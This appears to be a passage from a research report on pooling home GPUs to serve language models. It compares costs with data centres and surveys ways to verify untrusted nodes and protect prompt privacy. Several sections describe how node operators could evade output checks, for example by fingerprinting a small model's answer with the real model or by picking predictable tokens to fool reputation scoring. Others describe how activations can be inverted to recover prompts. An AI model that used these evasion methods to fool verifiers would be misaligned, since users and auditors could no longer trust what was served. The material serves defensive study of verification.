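A pool can avoid most of the internet's delays by giving each machine a whole model and separate work. Even then, a data centre gets more tokens from each chip because its memory is faster and it has thousands of requests to process at once.

### The speed of one answer

Memory bandwidth sets the top speed of a single answer:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

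The preview version of Mistral Large 4 activated 49 billion parameters per token, or 24.5 GB at 4 bits each. (Mistral lists 52 billion for the current version, which would lower the speeds below by 6 percent.) An RTX 5090, a home graphics card, reads up to 1.8 terabytes per second, so it could generate at most 73 tokens per second. An H100 could reach 135, and a B200, from Nvidia's next generation, could reach 327. The RTX 5090 figure is hypothetical because the card can hold only 32 GB of the 525 GB model.

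Real systems fall well short of these limits. *InferenceX Articles*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes a test of GLM-5, a large open-weight model that requires reading about 42 GB per token at 8 bits. Eight B200s together could read that much 1,500 times a second. The fastest run produced 494 tokens per second, using software built to serve one request at a time, while ordinary serving software produced 136 at 8 bits. The chips spent most of the remaining time starting and synchronising thousands of small calculations.

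On bandwidth alone, then, a B200 is worth about four and a half RTX 5090s.

### Sharing the reading among users

Batching, which shares the reading of the weights among requests, widens the gap. Epoch AI calculates the batch at which a chip spends as long on arithmetic as on reading:

batch size = bytes per weight × calculations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 at 16 bits, this comes to about 300 requests. With fewer, the arithmetic units wait for memory. In practice, the best batch is smaller when users want fast answers, because the chips also have to exchange more data when the batch is larger.

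A mixture-of-experts model needs far more requests per batch to get the same benefit. Two requests in a batch will usually need different experts, so the chip reads both sets and saves little. If each token chose its 4 of Mistral Large 4's 128 experts evenly and independently, the share of experts needed by a batch of b requests would be 1 − (1 − 4/128)ᵇ. Epoch AI uses the same formula and simplification.

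Judging by its size and active parameters, the model uses about 17 billion parameters for every token, and the other 1,033 billion are in the experts. The table applies the formula to those numbers and compares the result with that for an ordinary model of 49 billion parameters.

| Requests at once | Share of experts needed | Read per pass | Read per token | Ordinary model, read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
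| 1 | 3% | 24.5 GB | 24.5 GB | 24.5 GB |
| 8 | 22% | 124 GB | 15.5 GB | 3.1 GB |
| 32 | 64% | 338 GB | 10.6 GB | 0.8 GB |
| 256 | nearly all | 525 GB | 2.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 2,048 | all | 525 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.01 GB |

With 32 requests, the ordinary model reads 1/32 as much per token as it does for one user, while the mixture-of-experts model still reads more than 40% as much. Real routing is uneven, so some experts fill up sooner.

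The operator needs about 3,200 requests in progress for each expert to receive 100 tokens per pass, and each request's context store takes up memory too. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has an unusually compact store, at about 60 KB per token of conversation. If Mistral's model used the same amount per token and each conversation ran to 5,000 tokens, the stores would take 960 GB. Together with the weights, they would fill 47 RTX 5090s or nine B200s.

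Those chips also need very fast links. In expert parallelism, each chip holds a few experts from every layer. At each layer, the system sends a token's activations to the chips that hold its four experts and then collects the results, which takes two exchanges per layer. Epoch AI puts the basic delay of one exchange between data-centre chips at about 7 microseconds. An internet link with a 20-millisecond delay takes nearly 3,000 times as long, which rules out spreading experts among homes this way.

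DeepSeek serves its models with expert parallelism across many servers. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), this raises output by making batches larger and shortens delays because each chip reads only a few experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) cites measurements by the search company Perplexity in which each server produced more when more servers shared one model.

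Long conversations weaken the data centre's advantage, because requests can't share each other's context stores. At 100,000 tokens of context, a compact store like DeepSeek's adds 6 GB to what the chip must read for each token it generates. With such a store, a chip running Mistral's model would read about 30 GB per token for a lone user and about 6 GB per token in a full data-centre batch, a fivefold difference. At 5,000 tokens of context, the difference would be 45-fold.

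### What operators and testers have measured

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for its own service, which ran on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the account. Each eight-chip server that was generating text produced about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip, while each user received 20 to 22 per second. Over 24 hours, the service read 608 billion tokens of prompts, more than half of them from stored results, and wrote 168 billion.

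At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. Dividing that by the number of tokens written gives 52 cents per million, which includes the cost of processing prompts. These numbers come from DeepSeek, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

Newer hardware costs much less per token, especially when each user wants a fast answer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares H100s with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips joined by fast links, running DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. It uses a very large owner's costs, $2.31 per hour for a GB300 chip and $1.17 for an H100, and its cost per token counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. Dividing a chip's hourly cost by its cost per token gives its output in tokens per hour.

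| Speed for each user | GB300 rack, per million tokens | H100, per million tokens | GB300 output per chip | H100 output per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens/s | $0.08 | $1.19 | 8,000 tokens/s | 270 tokens/s |
| 70 tokens/s | $0.18 | $4.20 | 3,500 tokens/s | 77 tokens/s |
| 99 tokens/s | $0.29 | $13.92 | 2,200 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s |

The rack's advantage per chip is thus about 30-fold at the slowest speed and 96-fold at the fastest. Two things inflate these figures. First, SemiAnalysis warns that, for some systems that process prompts and write answers on separate chips, its cost calculations count only one of the two groups. Second, R1 at 8 bits takes 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a server of eight H100s, so the model needs a second server. Against the H200, a similar chip with more memory, SemiAnalysis's reported costs imply an advantage of 9 to 15 times per chip.

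A rack's advantage over a smaller server with chips of the same generation can disappear. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the latest round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which manufacturers and cloud companies submit results under common rules. When nobody is waiting for answers, R1 runs at about 7,400 tokens per second per chip on a server of eight B200s and 7,300 in racks of GB200s. When the test allows only 15 milliseconds per token, the GB200 rack falls to 3,300 per chip, and the hub lists no eight-chip result. A university with one good server can therefore match a rack's output per chip on overnight work if it has enough work to fill the batches.

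Newer models show the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at 1.1 cents per million tokens on both eight-chip B300 servers and GB300 racks. That figure is for simulated agent work at 50 tokens per second per user, where most of the tokens are earlier context that the system rereads cheaply at each step. For ordinary prompts at 200 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens, and one of the five systems can't reach that speed.

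Nobody has run a comparable test of these models on consumer hardware. The nearest figure comes from Mesh LLM's developer, who reported 10 tokens per second for a heavily compressed GLM 5.2 on two Mac Studios.

Small models allow a fairer comparison because a home card can hold one and run a full batch of requests. In NVIDIA's listing, a B300 runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 21,400 tokens per second. Knoop and Holtmann got 1,683 from an RTX 5090 with Qwen3-8B and 64 requests, so the B300 produced about 13 times as much. The ratio is rough because the models and prompts differ. At the GB300's hourly cost, perhaps four times the $0.56 an hour it costs to rent a gaming card, the B300's tokens would cost about 3 cents per million, compared with 9 cents on the gaming card.

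### Electricity per token

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs draw at peak load, because the rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling also use power. Nvidia rates the chips in its GB300 racks at up to 1,400 watts, so by that estimate each accounts for up to about 3.4 kilowatts of the facility's power.

An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, and a PC built around it perhaps 700. Dividing these figures by the speeds above, and assuming the same 1,400 watts for the B300, gives the energy per token.

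| Machine and model | Energy per token | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Home PC with an RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B | 0.42 joules | 0.12 kWh |
| B300 in a data centre, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 joules | 0.04 kWh |
| GB300 rack, DeepSeek R1 | 0.49 joules | 0.13 kWh |

The GB300 figure is based on MLPerf's result of about 7,000 tokens per second per chip, with at most 80 milliseconds per token. On a small model, the home PC uses two to three times as much electricity per token as the data centre. In the last row, a rack running R1, which has 671 billion parameters, uses only slightly more energy per token than the PC running a model with 8 billion.

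These estimates assume full batches and peak power on both sides. The PC does worse than estimated when it serves one person, because it reads all the weights for each token. Data centres also have quiet hours, though operators with many models can move chips from one model to another.

### When home electricity costs more than bought tokens

Supporters of pooling answer that idle hardware is already paid for, so only the electricity matters. That sets a simple test, which is whether the card produces enough tokens per hour to cover its power:

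break-even tokens per second = kilowatts × price per kWh ÷ (0.0036 × price per million tokens)

The table gives the answer for a 700-watt PC with electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American households pay, and at 40 cents, which is typical of expensive parts of Europe. The first two token prices are what Darkbloom charges for Gemma 4 26B and what it says others charge. The third is Mistral's own price for output from Mistral Large 4.

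| Price of bought tokens, per million | Break-even at 17 cents | Break-even at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $0.165 | 200 tokens/s | 471 tokens/s |
| $0.33 | 100 tokens/s | 236 tokens/s |
| $2.10 | 16 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |

When a card running a small model is busy enough to produce 1,683 tokens per second, its electricity costs about 2 cents per million tokens, far less than Darkbloom charges. One person using the card alone may pay more for electricity than Darkbloom charges for the same number of tokens. Llama 3 8B at 16 bits can't exceed 109 tokens per second for a single request, so if the PC drew full power at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost at least 30 cents per million tokens, nearly twice Darkbloom's price. The PC would probably draw less because the arithmetic units would be mostly idle, but even at half power the owner would save only about a cent per million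 tokens.

A pool must be very busy to run the largest models for less than a provider charges. Mistral Large 4 is a 610 GB file that takes 20 RTX 5090s to hold, and at 17 cents the 20 PCs must together produce about 315 tokens per second to beat Mistral's price. With delays of 20 milliseconds per link, the pool would generate a single answer at no more than 2.4 tokens per second, so it would need at least 130 answers in progress at all times. Cards that spend most of their time waiting use less than full power, which might halve the number of answers needed.

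Mistral could also charge less. DeepSeek calculated that if it had billed every token at R1's prices, its revenue would have been 6.5 times its costs. If Mistral's margin were similar and it cut its price to match its costs, each PC would have to generate about 100 tokens per second to break even, up from 16, because the owner's electricity bill would stay the same.

### How large the advantage is

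For a small model that fits on one card, the evidence suggests that the newest data-centre chips each produce about 13 times as much output as a pooled card when both have enough requests. The specifications suggest that an H100's advantage is closer to two or three times. Per unit of cost or electricity, the newest chips produce about three times as much. A pool with many cheap cards could overcome a gap of that size by adding members, as long as it could keep them busy.

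Splitting a huge model among homes widens the gap in output per chip to between 40 and 200 times. On 100-megabit connections, the links limit a chain to about 930 tokens per second, assuming activations as small as LLaMA-30B's, or 46 tokens per second for each of the 20 cards that hold Mistral Large 4. DeepSeek's H800s produced 40 times as much per chip in 2025 on a model of similar design, and GB300 racks produce 200 times as much when no one is waiting for a reply. With uploads of 20 megabits per second, both ratios would be about five times larger. An RTX 5090 has half the memory bandwidth of an H100, but in the 100-megabit chain it would deliver about a fortieth of an H100's output.

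Companies that sell work done on idle gaming PCs have mostly avoided the problem. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (Tom's Hardware) reports that two of them, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, are focusing on smaller open models.

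## Checking strangers' results and keeping prompts private

Running small models on idle gaming PCs avoids the long chains of machines, but customers still have to send their work to owners they have never met. An owner might return something other than what the customer asked for, to save money or do harm. The owner might also read, copy or sell whatever the customer sends.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on checking AI services, lists ways a host can save money without users noticing. It can run a smaller model at busy times, store the weights with fewer bits than advertised, skip layers, cut long prompts short or reuse an old answer to a similar question. If the host does any of this only occasionally, users can't tell from the text alone. A malicious host could also slip a false fact or harmful code into an answer.

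### Running the job twice

A pool can compare several machines' results for the same job, as BOINC does. For a language model, this doubles or triples the computing and only works if honest machines produce matching results, which they often don't.

Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The differences are usually tiny, but they can decide between two almost tied tokens, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered one prompt 1,000 times. The software always chose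 the most probable token, but the runs produced 80 different answers.

Engineers can remove these differences by fixing the order of additions, as long as everyone uses the same type of chip and the same software. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a network built this way. Other machines can re-run a disputed answer, and an operator whose output doesn't match loses a deposit. The outputs must match to the last bit, or an honest operator could be mistaken for a cheat. A pool of gaming cards would therefore have to check each card against others of the same type. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce a GPU's rounding behaviour for auditors, which could ease that restriction.

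Repeating a job on several machines also fails as a check if one person controls those machines. Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Suppose a pool has 100 honest nodes and an attacker registers 100 more, all running on one computer. The attacker then receives both copies of a job about a quarter of the time, or all three copies about an eighth of the time if the pool runs each job three times. The attacker can return matching wrong answers, which the pool accepts.

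### Random checks and fines

A checker that the pool trusts can instead re-run a random sample of jobs and fine the cheats. The required fine depends on how often the checker does this.

Suppose a node earns 10 cents per job. Running the right model costs the owner 4 cents and running a smaller one costs 1 cent, so cheating saves 3 cents. If the checker samples a share q of the jobs, and a cheat who is caught loses the payment and a fine F, cheating doesn't pay when:

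q × (10 + F) > 3, or F > 3/q − 10 (in cents)

| Share of jobs checked | Smallest fine that deters | Fine in jobs' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | 0 |
| 10% | $0.20 | 2 |
| 1% | $2.90 | 29 |
| 0.1% | $29.90 | 299 |

If the check catches only half of the cheating in the jobs it examines, q is effectively halved, and the fine at a 1 percent sampling rate rises to $5.90. If it wrongly flags honest nodes in 1 percent of checks, the smallest fine costs them an average of 0.03 cents per job at any sampling rate.

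But the pool has to be able to collect the fine. Someone with nothing at stake can return under a new name, so the pool needs to take a deposit or hold back earnings. Lin and Zhang's busy home card would take more than three weeks to earn a $30 deposit. A volunteer pool can only expel people, who can then rejoin under new names.

Fines also do little against sabotage. If 1 percent of jobs are checked, an attacker who tampers with a single answer escapes detection 99 percent of the time, and the damage to the victim may be worth far more to the attacker than the deposit. Sampling works well against owners who cut costs on every job, since a node that cheats 500 times has a 99.3 percent chance of being checked at least once.

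### Fingerprints of the model's work

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the checker already has all the tokens and can run them through the model in one pass, like a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues say that this is often three to five times as fast as generation. Jaghouar and colleagues, who checked contributors' answers in INTELLECT-2, say it can be up to 100 times as fast. The checker still needs a way to compare results that ignores harmless rounding differences.

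INTELLECT-2 used a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe. It works as follows:

1. Every 32 tokens, the node takes the activations of the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest, which rounding affects least.
2. It encodes their positions and values in 258 bytes and sends these with the answer.
3. The checker runs the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the same 128 numbers. It rejects the answer if more than 38 differ in rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much on average.

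In tests on A100 and RTX 4090 cards with several versions of the software, honest machines never had more than 28 mismatches. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, although most of the researchers work at Prime Intellect, which relies on it. The fingerprint adds 8 bytes per token, about twice the size of the text, and the node needs 0.26 milliseconds per token to make it.

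Ong and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in the method. A node can write the answer with a small model, run the correct model over the finished text once, and send genuine fingerprints. The user gets the small model's answer and the check passes. Small reductions in precision and slight changes to the prompt or weights are also hard to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by checking how the node chose its tokens. Serving software commonly adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the highest total. If the node and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, so they should nearly always pick the same token. When they differ, the checker measures how far the node's token fell short:

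gap = checker's total for its own choice − checker's total for the node's choice

Many large gaps suggest a different model, while a tiny gap suggests rounding. Honest machines produced exactly the same token more than 98 percent of the time. The test separated a 4-bit model from the advertised 16-bit one almost perfectly after 300 tokens, and it needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit context store. The test sends no extra data. A variant that also compares compressed activations needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model, but it can't check how the node chose its tokens.

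Mixed hardware makes small deviations harder to detect. With a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, the normal variation between A100 and H200 chips was large enough to hide a small change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. The tests didn't include gaming cards, so a pool would first have to measure how much results vary between its members' cards when everyone runs the model correctly. It would also have to specify the exact compressed model file that everyone runs.

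### Mathematical proof and sealed chips

A cryptographic proof can show that a machine did a calculation correctly without anyone repeating it, but producing one is still very slow for language models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another for each pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a lighter check, says that such proofs generally take minutes per query.

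Proving only random pieces of the calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends this approach to a 70-billion-parameter model, which it divides into 163 pieces. The node commits to all of its results before it learns which pieces it must prove. In the tested set-up, it proves two fixed pieces and three random ones, so a single bad piece among the other 161 has a 3 in 161 chance of being caught. If every job in the earlier example went through this check, the fine for cheating on one piece per job would have to exceed $1.51. A node that ran a smaller model throughout would get most pieces wrong and almost certainly fail the check.

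Proofs also matter less for open-weight models. One of the main attractions of proofs is that a company can prove what it ran without revealing its weights, which is a goal of *FlashProve-Next*. But anyone can download an open model and re-run a sample of the work, so a proof mainly helps users who don't have the hardware to do that.

Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner can't look into. The chip can send a signed report of the software it is running. The best-known version for AI is on Nvidia's data-centre chips. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing AI services, cites an overhead of about 20 percent on an H100 and notes that only certain Nvidia hardware supports it. In *PlanetServe*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured less than 1 percent extra delay, but they sent 20 requests per second both with and without the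 protection, so their test couldn't show whether it lowers the chip's maximum output.

The protection would be ideal for a pool because it addresses both cheating and snooping. But most households don't own such a chip, and a node's owner can physically tamper with it, so it is harder to defend than a machine in a guarded building. The pool would also depend on Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in the industry, to confirm that the chips are genuine.

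### PlanetServe

PlanetServe is the most complete attempt to combine these defences for a pool in which every node holds a whole model. Fang and colleagues presented it at NSDI, a networking conference, in May 2026. The system is meant to organise the network, keep messages private, send requests to the right node, and check the quality of the answers.

The checking falls to a committee of known institutions, such as university research teams. A committee member sends ordinary-looking questions to the nodes through the same anonymous channel that users have, so that a node can't behave well only when someone is testing it. The committee then runs the node's answer through its own copy of the model and works out the probability of each token. The score for an answer is the geometric mean of those probabilities. A node's reputation after each round is:

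new reputation = 0.4 × old reputation + 0.6 × average score in this round

If a node with a reputation of 0.7 starts scoring 0.2, its reputation falls to 0.40 after one round. After the second bad round, a penalty cuts the weight of the new score from 0.6 to about 0.35, and the reputation drops to 0.23. The committee marks a node as untrusted when its reputation is below 0.4.

The researchers tested this on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, with cheating nodes running models of 1 or 3 billion parameters instead. After the first round of 50 questions, the honest node's reputation was clearly different from the others'. One A100 can check about 20 answers a minute, enough to test nearly 600 nodes 50 times a day.

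A dishonest node might still pass by choosing safer tokens, because the score measures how predictable its text is to the committee's model. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this kind of adjustment against a test based on the same quantity, the test did little better than chance. Fang and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish two models whose outputs are statistically similar.

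Fake identities are more dangerous on the committee than among the nodes. The voting rules work as long as fewer than a third of the members are dishonest, so a committee of ten can have three dishonest members. PlanetServe therefore requires real-world credentials and rotates the membership. This makes fake members harder to add, but it also makes the pool depend on a small group of trusted institutions.

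To hide who sent a prompt, PlanetServe has the user's computer encrypt it and split the encrypted text and the key into four pieces, any three of which can restore the prompt. Each piece travels through three other users' computers to the node running the model, which can read the prompt but doesn't learn the sender's address. Splitting a message and putting it back together each take about 0.3 milliseconds. In a simulation of 10,000 users, 5 percent of them malicious, PlanetServe scored 0.965 for anonymity on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.954 for the method the Tor network uses.

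PlanetServe also sends requests to nodes that already hold the context store for the same opening text, which cut delays by more than half compared with a design that doesn't share stores. A central operator can share stores too, and a central server that split the model across its eight chips had the highest throughput of all. The team ran its experiments on 16 rented machines in a public cloud with artificial delays, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on computers in strangers' homes.

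### What a node can read

Hiding the sender's address does little to protect someone who asks a model to improve a CV, because the text contains the person's name. A node with a full copy of a model needs the prompt in readable form to process it.

When a pool splits a model by layers, the machines in the middle receive activations instead of words, but they can still work backwards to the text because the weights are public. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack in which a node searches for the input that would produce the activations it received, then picks the nearest token at each position. This can recover the entire prompt. The paper also cites a proof that different prompts almost always lead to different activations, so passing through the early layers doesn't erase the text.

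*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) recovered inputs from the internal states of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Researchers had hoped that later layers would hide more, and *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions early work on other neural networks in which such attacks grew much weaker with depth. Answers are also at risk, because every new token passes through the machine that holds the middle layers. In *From Prompts to Responses* (2026), the party running that machine tries to reconstruct both sides of the conversation.

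Sending each node less data may not do much to keep prompts private. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studied a model that carries a running summary of the conversation. An observer who saw a random 0.149 percent of that summary identified a private fact about a person 69 percent of the time in one run and 83 percent in another, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This setting differs from a chain of home computers, but the result shows that a small amount of internal data can reveal private information.

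A long chain also exposes the prompt to more people. If 1 percent of owners snoop, a request that passes through 26 homes has a 23 percent chance of reaching at least one snooper. Repeating a job on several nodes or re-running real requests to check them has the same drawback. PlanetServe avoids that problem by testing nodes with invented questions.

The available defences are costly:

- A user's computer can add random noise to the prompt or activations before sending them. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) examines the trade-off, in which more noise protects the text better but makes the answers less useful.
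- Cryptographic methods let machines compute on data they can't read. *PermLLM* (2024) took about three seconds per token with a 6-billion-parameter model, so a 1,000-token answer would take 50 minutes. It also needs a third party that follows the rules.
- Secure hardware keeps the text readable only inside the sealed part of the chip, at the modest cost described above, but few home machines have it.

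### Commercial hosts cut corners too

People who avoid pools usually send their prompts to a single company, which can also read them and run something other than the advertised model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Its researchers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin, collected about ten answers per prompt from each service and from Meta's published weights, then counted how often the characters at each position matched. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources, the service's model probably differs from Meta's.

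Eleven of the 31 services failed, including all of those from the search company Perplexity. Some services' outputs differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a different model's would. Each audit cost less than a dollar and needed no help from the company running the service. In simulations, the test caught a typical alteration about 77 percent of the time, so it may have missed some altered services. A difference doesn't prove the answers were worse. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

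Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by the Chinese company Moonshot AI of companies hosting its Kimi K2 model. Some hosts matched the reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on a rough measure of how the model uses tools. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models and found that some outputs differed measurably from the official ones.

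Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at the speed and reliability of companies hosting open models in the last quarter of 2025. Prices for the same model mostly stayed within 5 percent of the developer's own, but speed and maximum conversation length varied widely. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3 percent of requests, others to nearly 5 percent. Some returned an empty reply marked as a success. The researchers, who work for the service that collected the data, didn't test answer quality.

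These results narrow the gap between a company and a pool on the risk of cheating, because a buyer should test both, but they narrow it less on privacy. A company is one named party that a customer can sue and a regulator can inspect, while a request to an open pool may reach several anonymous people.

### Which pools can skip the checks

A pool can do without most of this machinery if its members already trust one another, as OpenTela's trust lists assume, but honest members can still make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. An occasional test question would catch many such faults.

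Strangers can also safely do work whose answers anyone can check with little computation, such as searching for formal proofs of public conjectures. Software repairs are almost as suitable, although code that passes its tests can still contain something harmful.

Most tests so far have used cheating methods that the researchers designed themselves, so open pools that handle private or hard-to-check requests need to be tested against people who are really trying to beat them. A pool of several hundred home machines could secretly pay 50 owners to cheat in any way they liked and let them keep the savings until they were caught. Other owners could earn a prize for recovering invented medical letters from the requests they handled. The organisers would record how many cheating owners they caught, how many honest owners they accused and how much computing the checks used. On present evidence,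 they would probably catch most owners who swapped in a much smaller model, but the letters would be easy to read on any machine without secure hardware.

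## Free-riding and governance in pools and cooperatives

Members who trust one another can skip most checks on each other's answers, but an honest member may still free-ride by using more computing power than they contribute.

### What a member gains by leaving the PC off

Suppose 100 owners of an RTX 5090 form a pool and share its output equally. At the 1,683 tokens per second that Knoop and Holtmann measured, one card produces about 6 million tokens an hour, which would cost about $1 at Darkbloom's price. The PC uses about 12 cents of electricity in that hour at typical American rates. When a member contributes an hour, each of the 100 members gets 1 cent of value, and the contributor alone pays the 12 cents. The table shows one member's gain per hour.

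| Other members contributing | This member contributes | This member doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 cents | 0 cents |
| 50 | 39 cents | 50 cents |
| 99 | 88 cents | 99 cents |

Whatever the others do, each member is 11 cents better off not running the PC. But if no one runs one, they all get nothing instead of 88 cents each.

The temptation to free-ride depends on the size of the pool. In a pool of n members, the contributor's own share of the hour is worth 100/n cents, which exceeds the 12 cents of electricity only if n is eight or less. On these numbers, a few friends need no rules. In larger pools, people contribute for other reasons, as Folding@home's volunteers did, or because the rules make it worthwhile.

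Open-source software can have many free-riders without harm because copying a program takes nothing away from anyone else. The same is true of open weights, but a chip-hour that one member uses is unavailable to the rest. Unused chip-hours cannot be stored, so a free-rider who uses chips that would otherwise be idle costs the pool only some electricity. Free-riding does harm at busy times, when it delays other people's requests.

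### Gnutella and the missing 70 percent

Gnutella was a file-sharing network with no central server, where users could offer files from their own computers. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled the network's messages over 24 hours. Almost 70 percent of users shared no files, and the top 1 percent of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses. Free-riders were spread evenly across internet domains. The people who did share often had files that nobody particularly wanted. Adar and Huberman warned that free-riding slowed the network, made it more vulnerable and could lead to its collapse.

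An AI pool with the same pattern might list 10,000 members but depend on a few dozen machines. Losing a handful of those machines would badly damage the pool, and their owners would have a lot of influence over the other members. The equivalent of the unwanted file would be a graphics card with too little memory, or one that is online only when nobody is using the pool.

*The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* models such networks mathematically and finds that they can work well despite heavy free-riding. This is more plausible for file sharing than for pooled computing, because everyone who downloads a popular file can become another source of it, while getting an answer from an AI pool doesn't give the user any computing power to contribute.

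In a passage that Declan reproduced on the Politech mailing list, Adar and Huberman also suggested remedying free-riding by turning the public good into a private one, through a market in which users buy and sell processing resources. Designers have since tried several versions of this idea and some alternatives.

### Ways to reward contributors

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
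| Public credit | The project publishes how much work each person has done | Credit buys nothing, so it motivates only people who enjoy the ranking, and a few of them cheat |
| Tit-for-tat | Each machine serves those that are serving it | Both sides must want something from each other at the same time |
| Priority points | Contributors earn a better place in the queue | Points matter only when there is a queue |
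| Mutual credit | Each job moves units from the user's account to the machine owner's | Some members only earn and others only spend |
| Tradable tokens | The network pays contributors in something they can sell | People work for the token, whether or not the work is useful |
| Fees and quotas | Users pay, or get a fixed allowance | Fees exclude the poor, and quotas leave chips idle at quiet times |

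BOINC rewards volunteers with public credit, which suits scientific projects because the volunteers don't want to use the pooled computing power themselves, whereas most members of an AI pool do.

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system from 2001, is the best-known case of tit-for-tat. Each computer sends pieces of a file to the few others that are sending it pieces fastest, and to one chosen at random so that newcomers can get started. This works because everyone downloading a film has pieces the others need. In an AI pool, the person asking a question usually has nothing the machine's owner needs at that moment. An owner in Toronto and one in Tokyo could lend each other their graphics cards overnight, but someone would have to keep a record of who owes what.

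AI Horde, a volunteer network for generating images and text, tracks what users contribute and consume in points called kudos. The network's founder, dbzer0, explains in *The Kudos-based economy for the KoboldAI Horde* that each request takes as many kudos from the user as it gives to the machine's owner. Users without kudos can still send requests, but their balance goes below zero. Anonymous users share one account, whose debt keeps growing. Users in debt get a lower place in the queue.

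The current rules are similar. According to AI Horde's documentation, anonymous users start with 0 kudos, registered users have at least 25, and users with equal balances can expect answers in about the same time. Some jobs require kudos, and AI Horde's server can reject a request from someone who doesn't have enough. Owners who never spend the kudos they earn are in effect donating them. The terms of service forbid buying or selling kudos, according to AI Horde's introduction to the service.

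Ranking people by balance suits a network of idle chips quite well. At quiet times, serving free-riders uses very little that the network needs for anything else, and at busy times they wait behind the contributors. But the points have to reflect the resources each job uses. The founder originally set the points for each job by hand. According to dbzer0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*, the network later switched to a small neural network that predicts how long a job will take. It also added a deduction of one kudos per request, because users could split one prompt into several.

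A ranking also does little to determine how much a person may use. An early contributor with a large balance could stay near the front of the queue for years after switching off their machine, while a newcomer with a good GPU would start behind them.

Quotas are simpler. The Public AI Inference Utility, for example, limits developers to 20 requests a minute. But a request limit counts a 100-token reply the same as a 100,000-token chain of reasoning, which takes about a thousand times as much computation to generate.

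### Bittensor and the trouble with valuable tokens

Bittensor pays its contributors in a cryptocurrency called TAO. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) gives TAO's total market value as $3.4 billion in March 2026. The network then had 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or predicting protein shapes. Each subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners do the work, and validators score it. The network creates new tokens and gives 41 percent of each subnet's share to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the subnet's owner.

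Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the amount of TAO that they and their backers have locked up. For each miner, the network finds the stake-weighted median of the validators' scores and lowers scores that exceed it. If one validator holds 60 percent of the stake and gives a miner 0.2 out of 1, while two others holding the remaining 40 percent give it 0.9, the median is 0.2, and the large holder's score determines the miner's pay.

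That makes the distribution of stake important. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets, acting together, could have controlled a majority of the stake. Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets.

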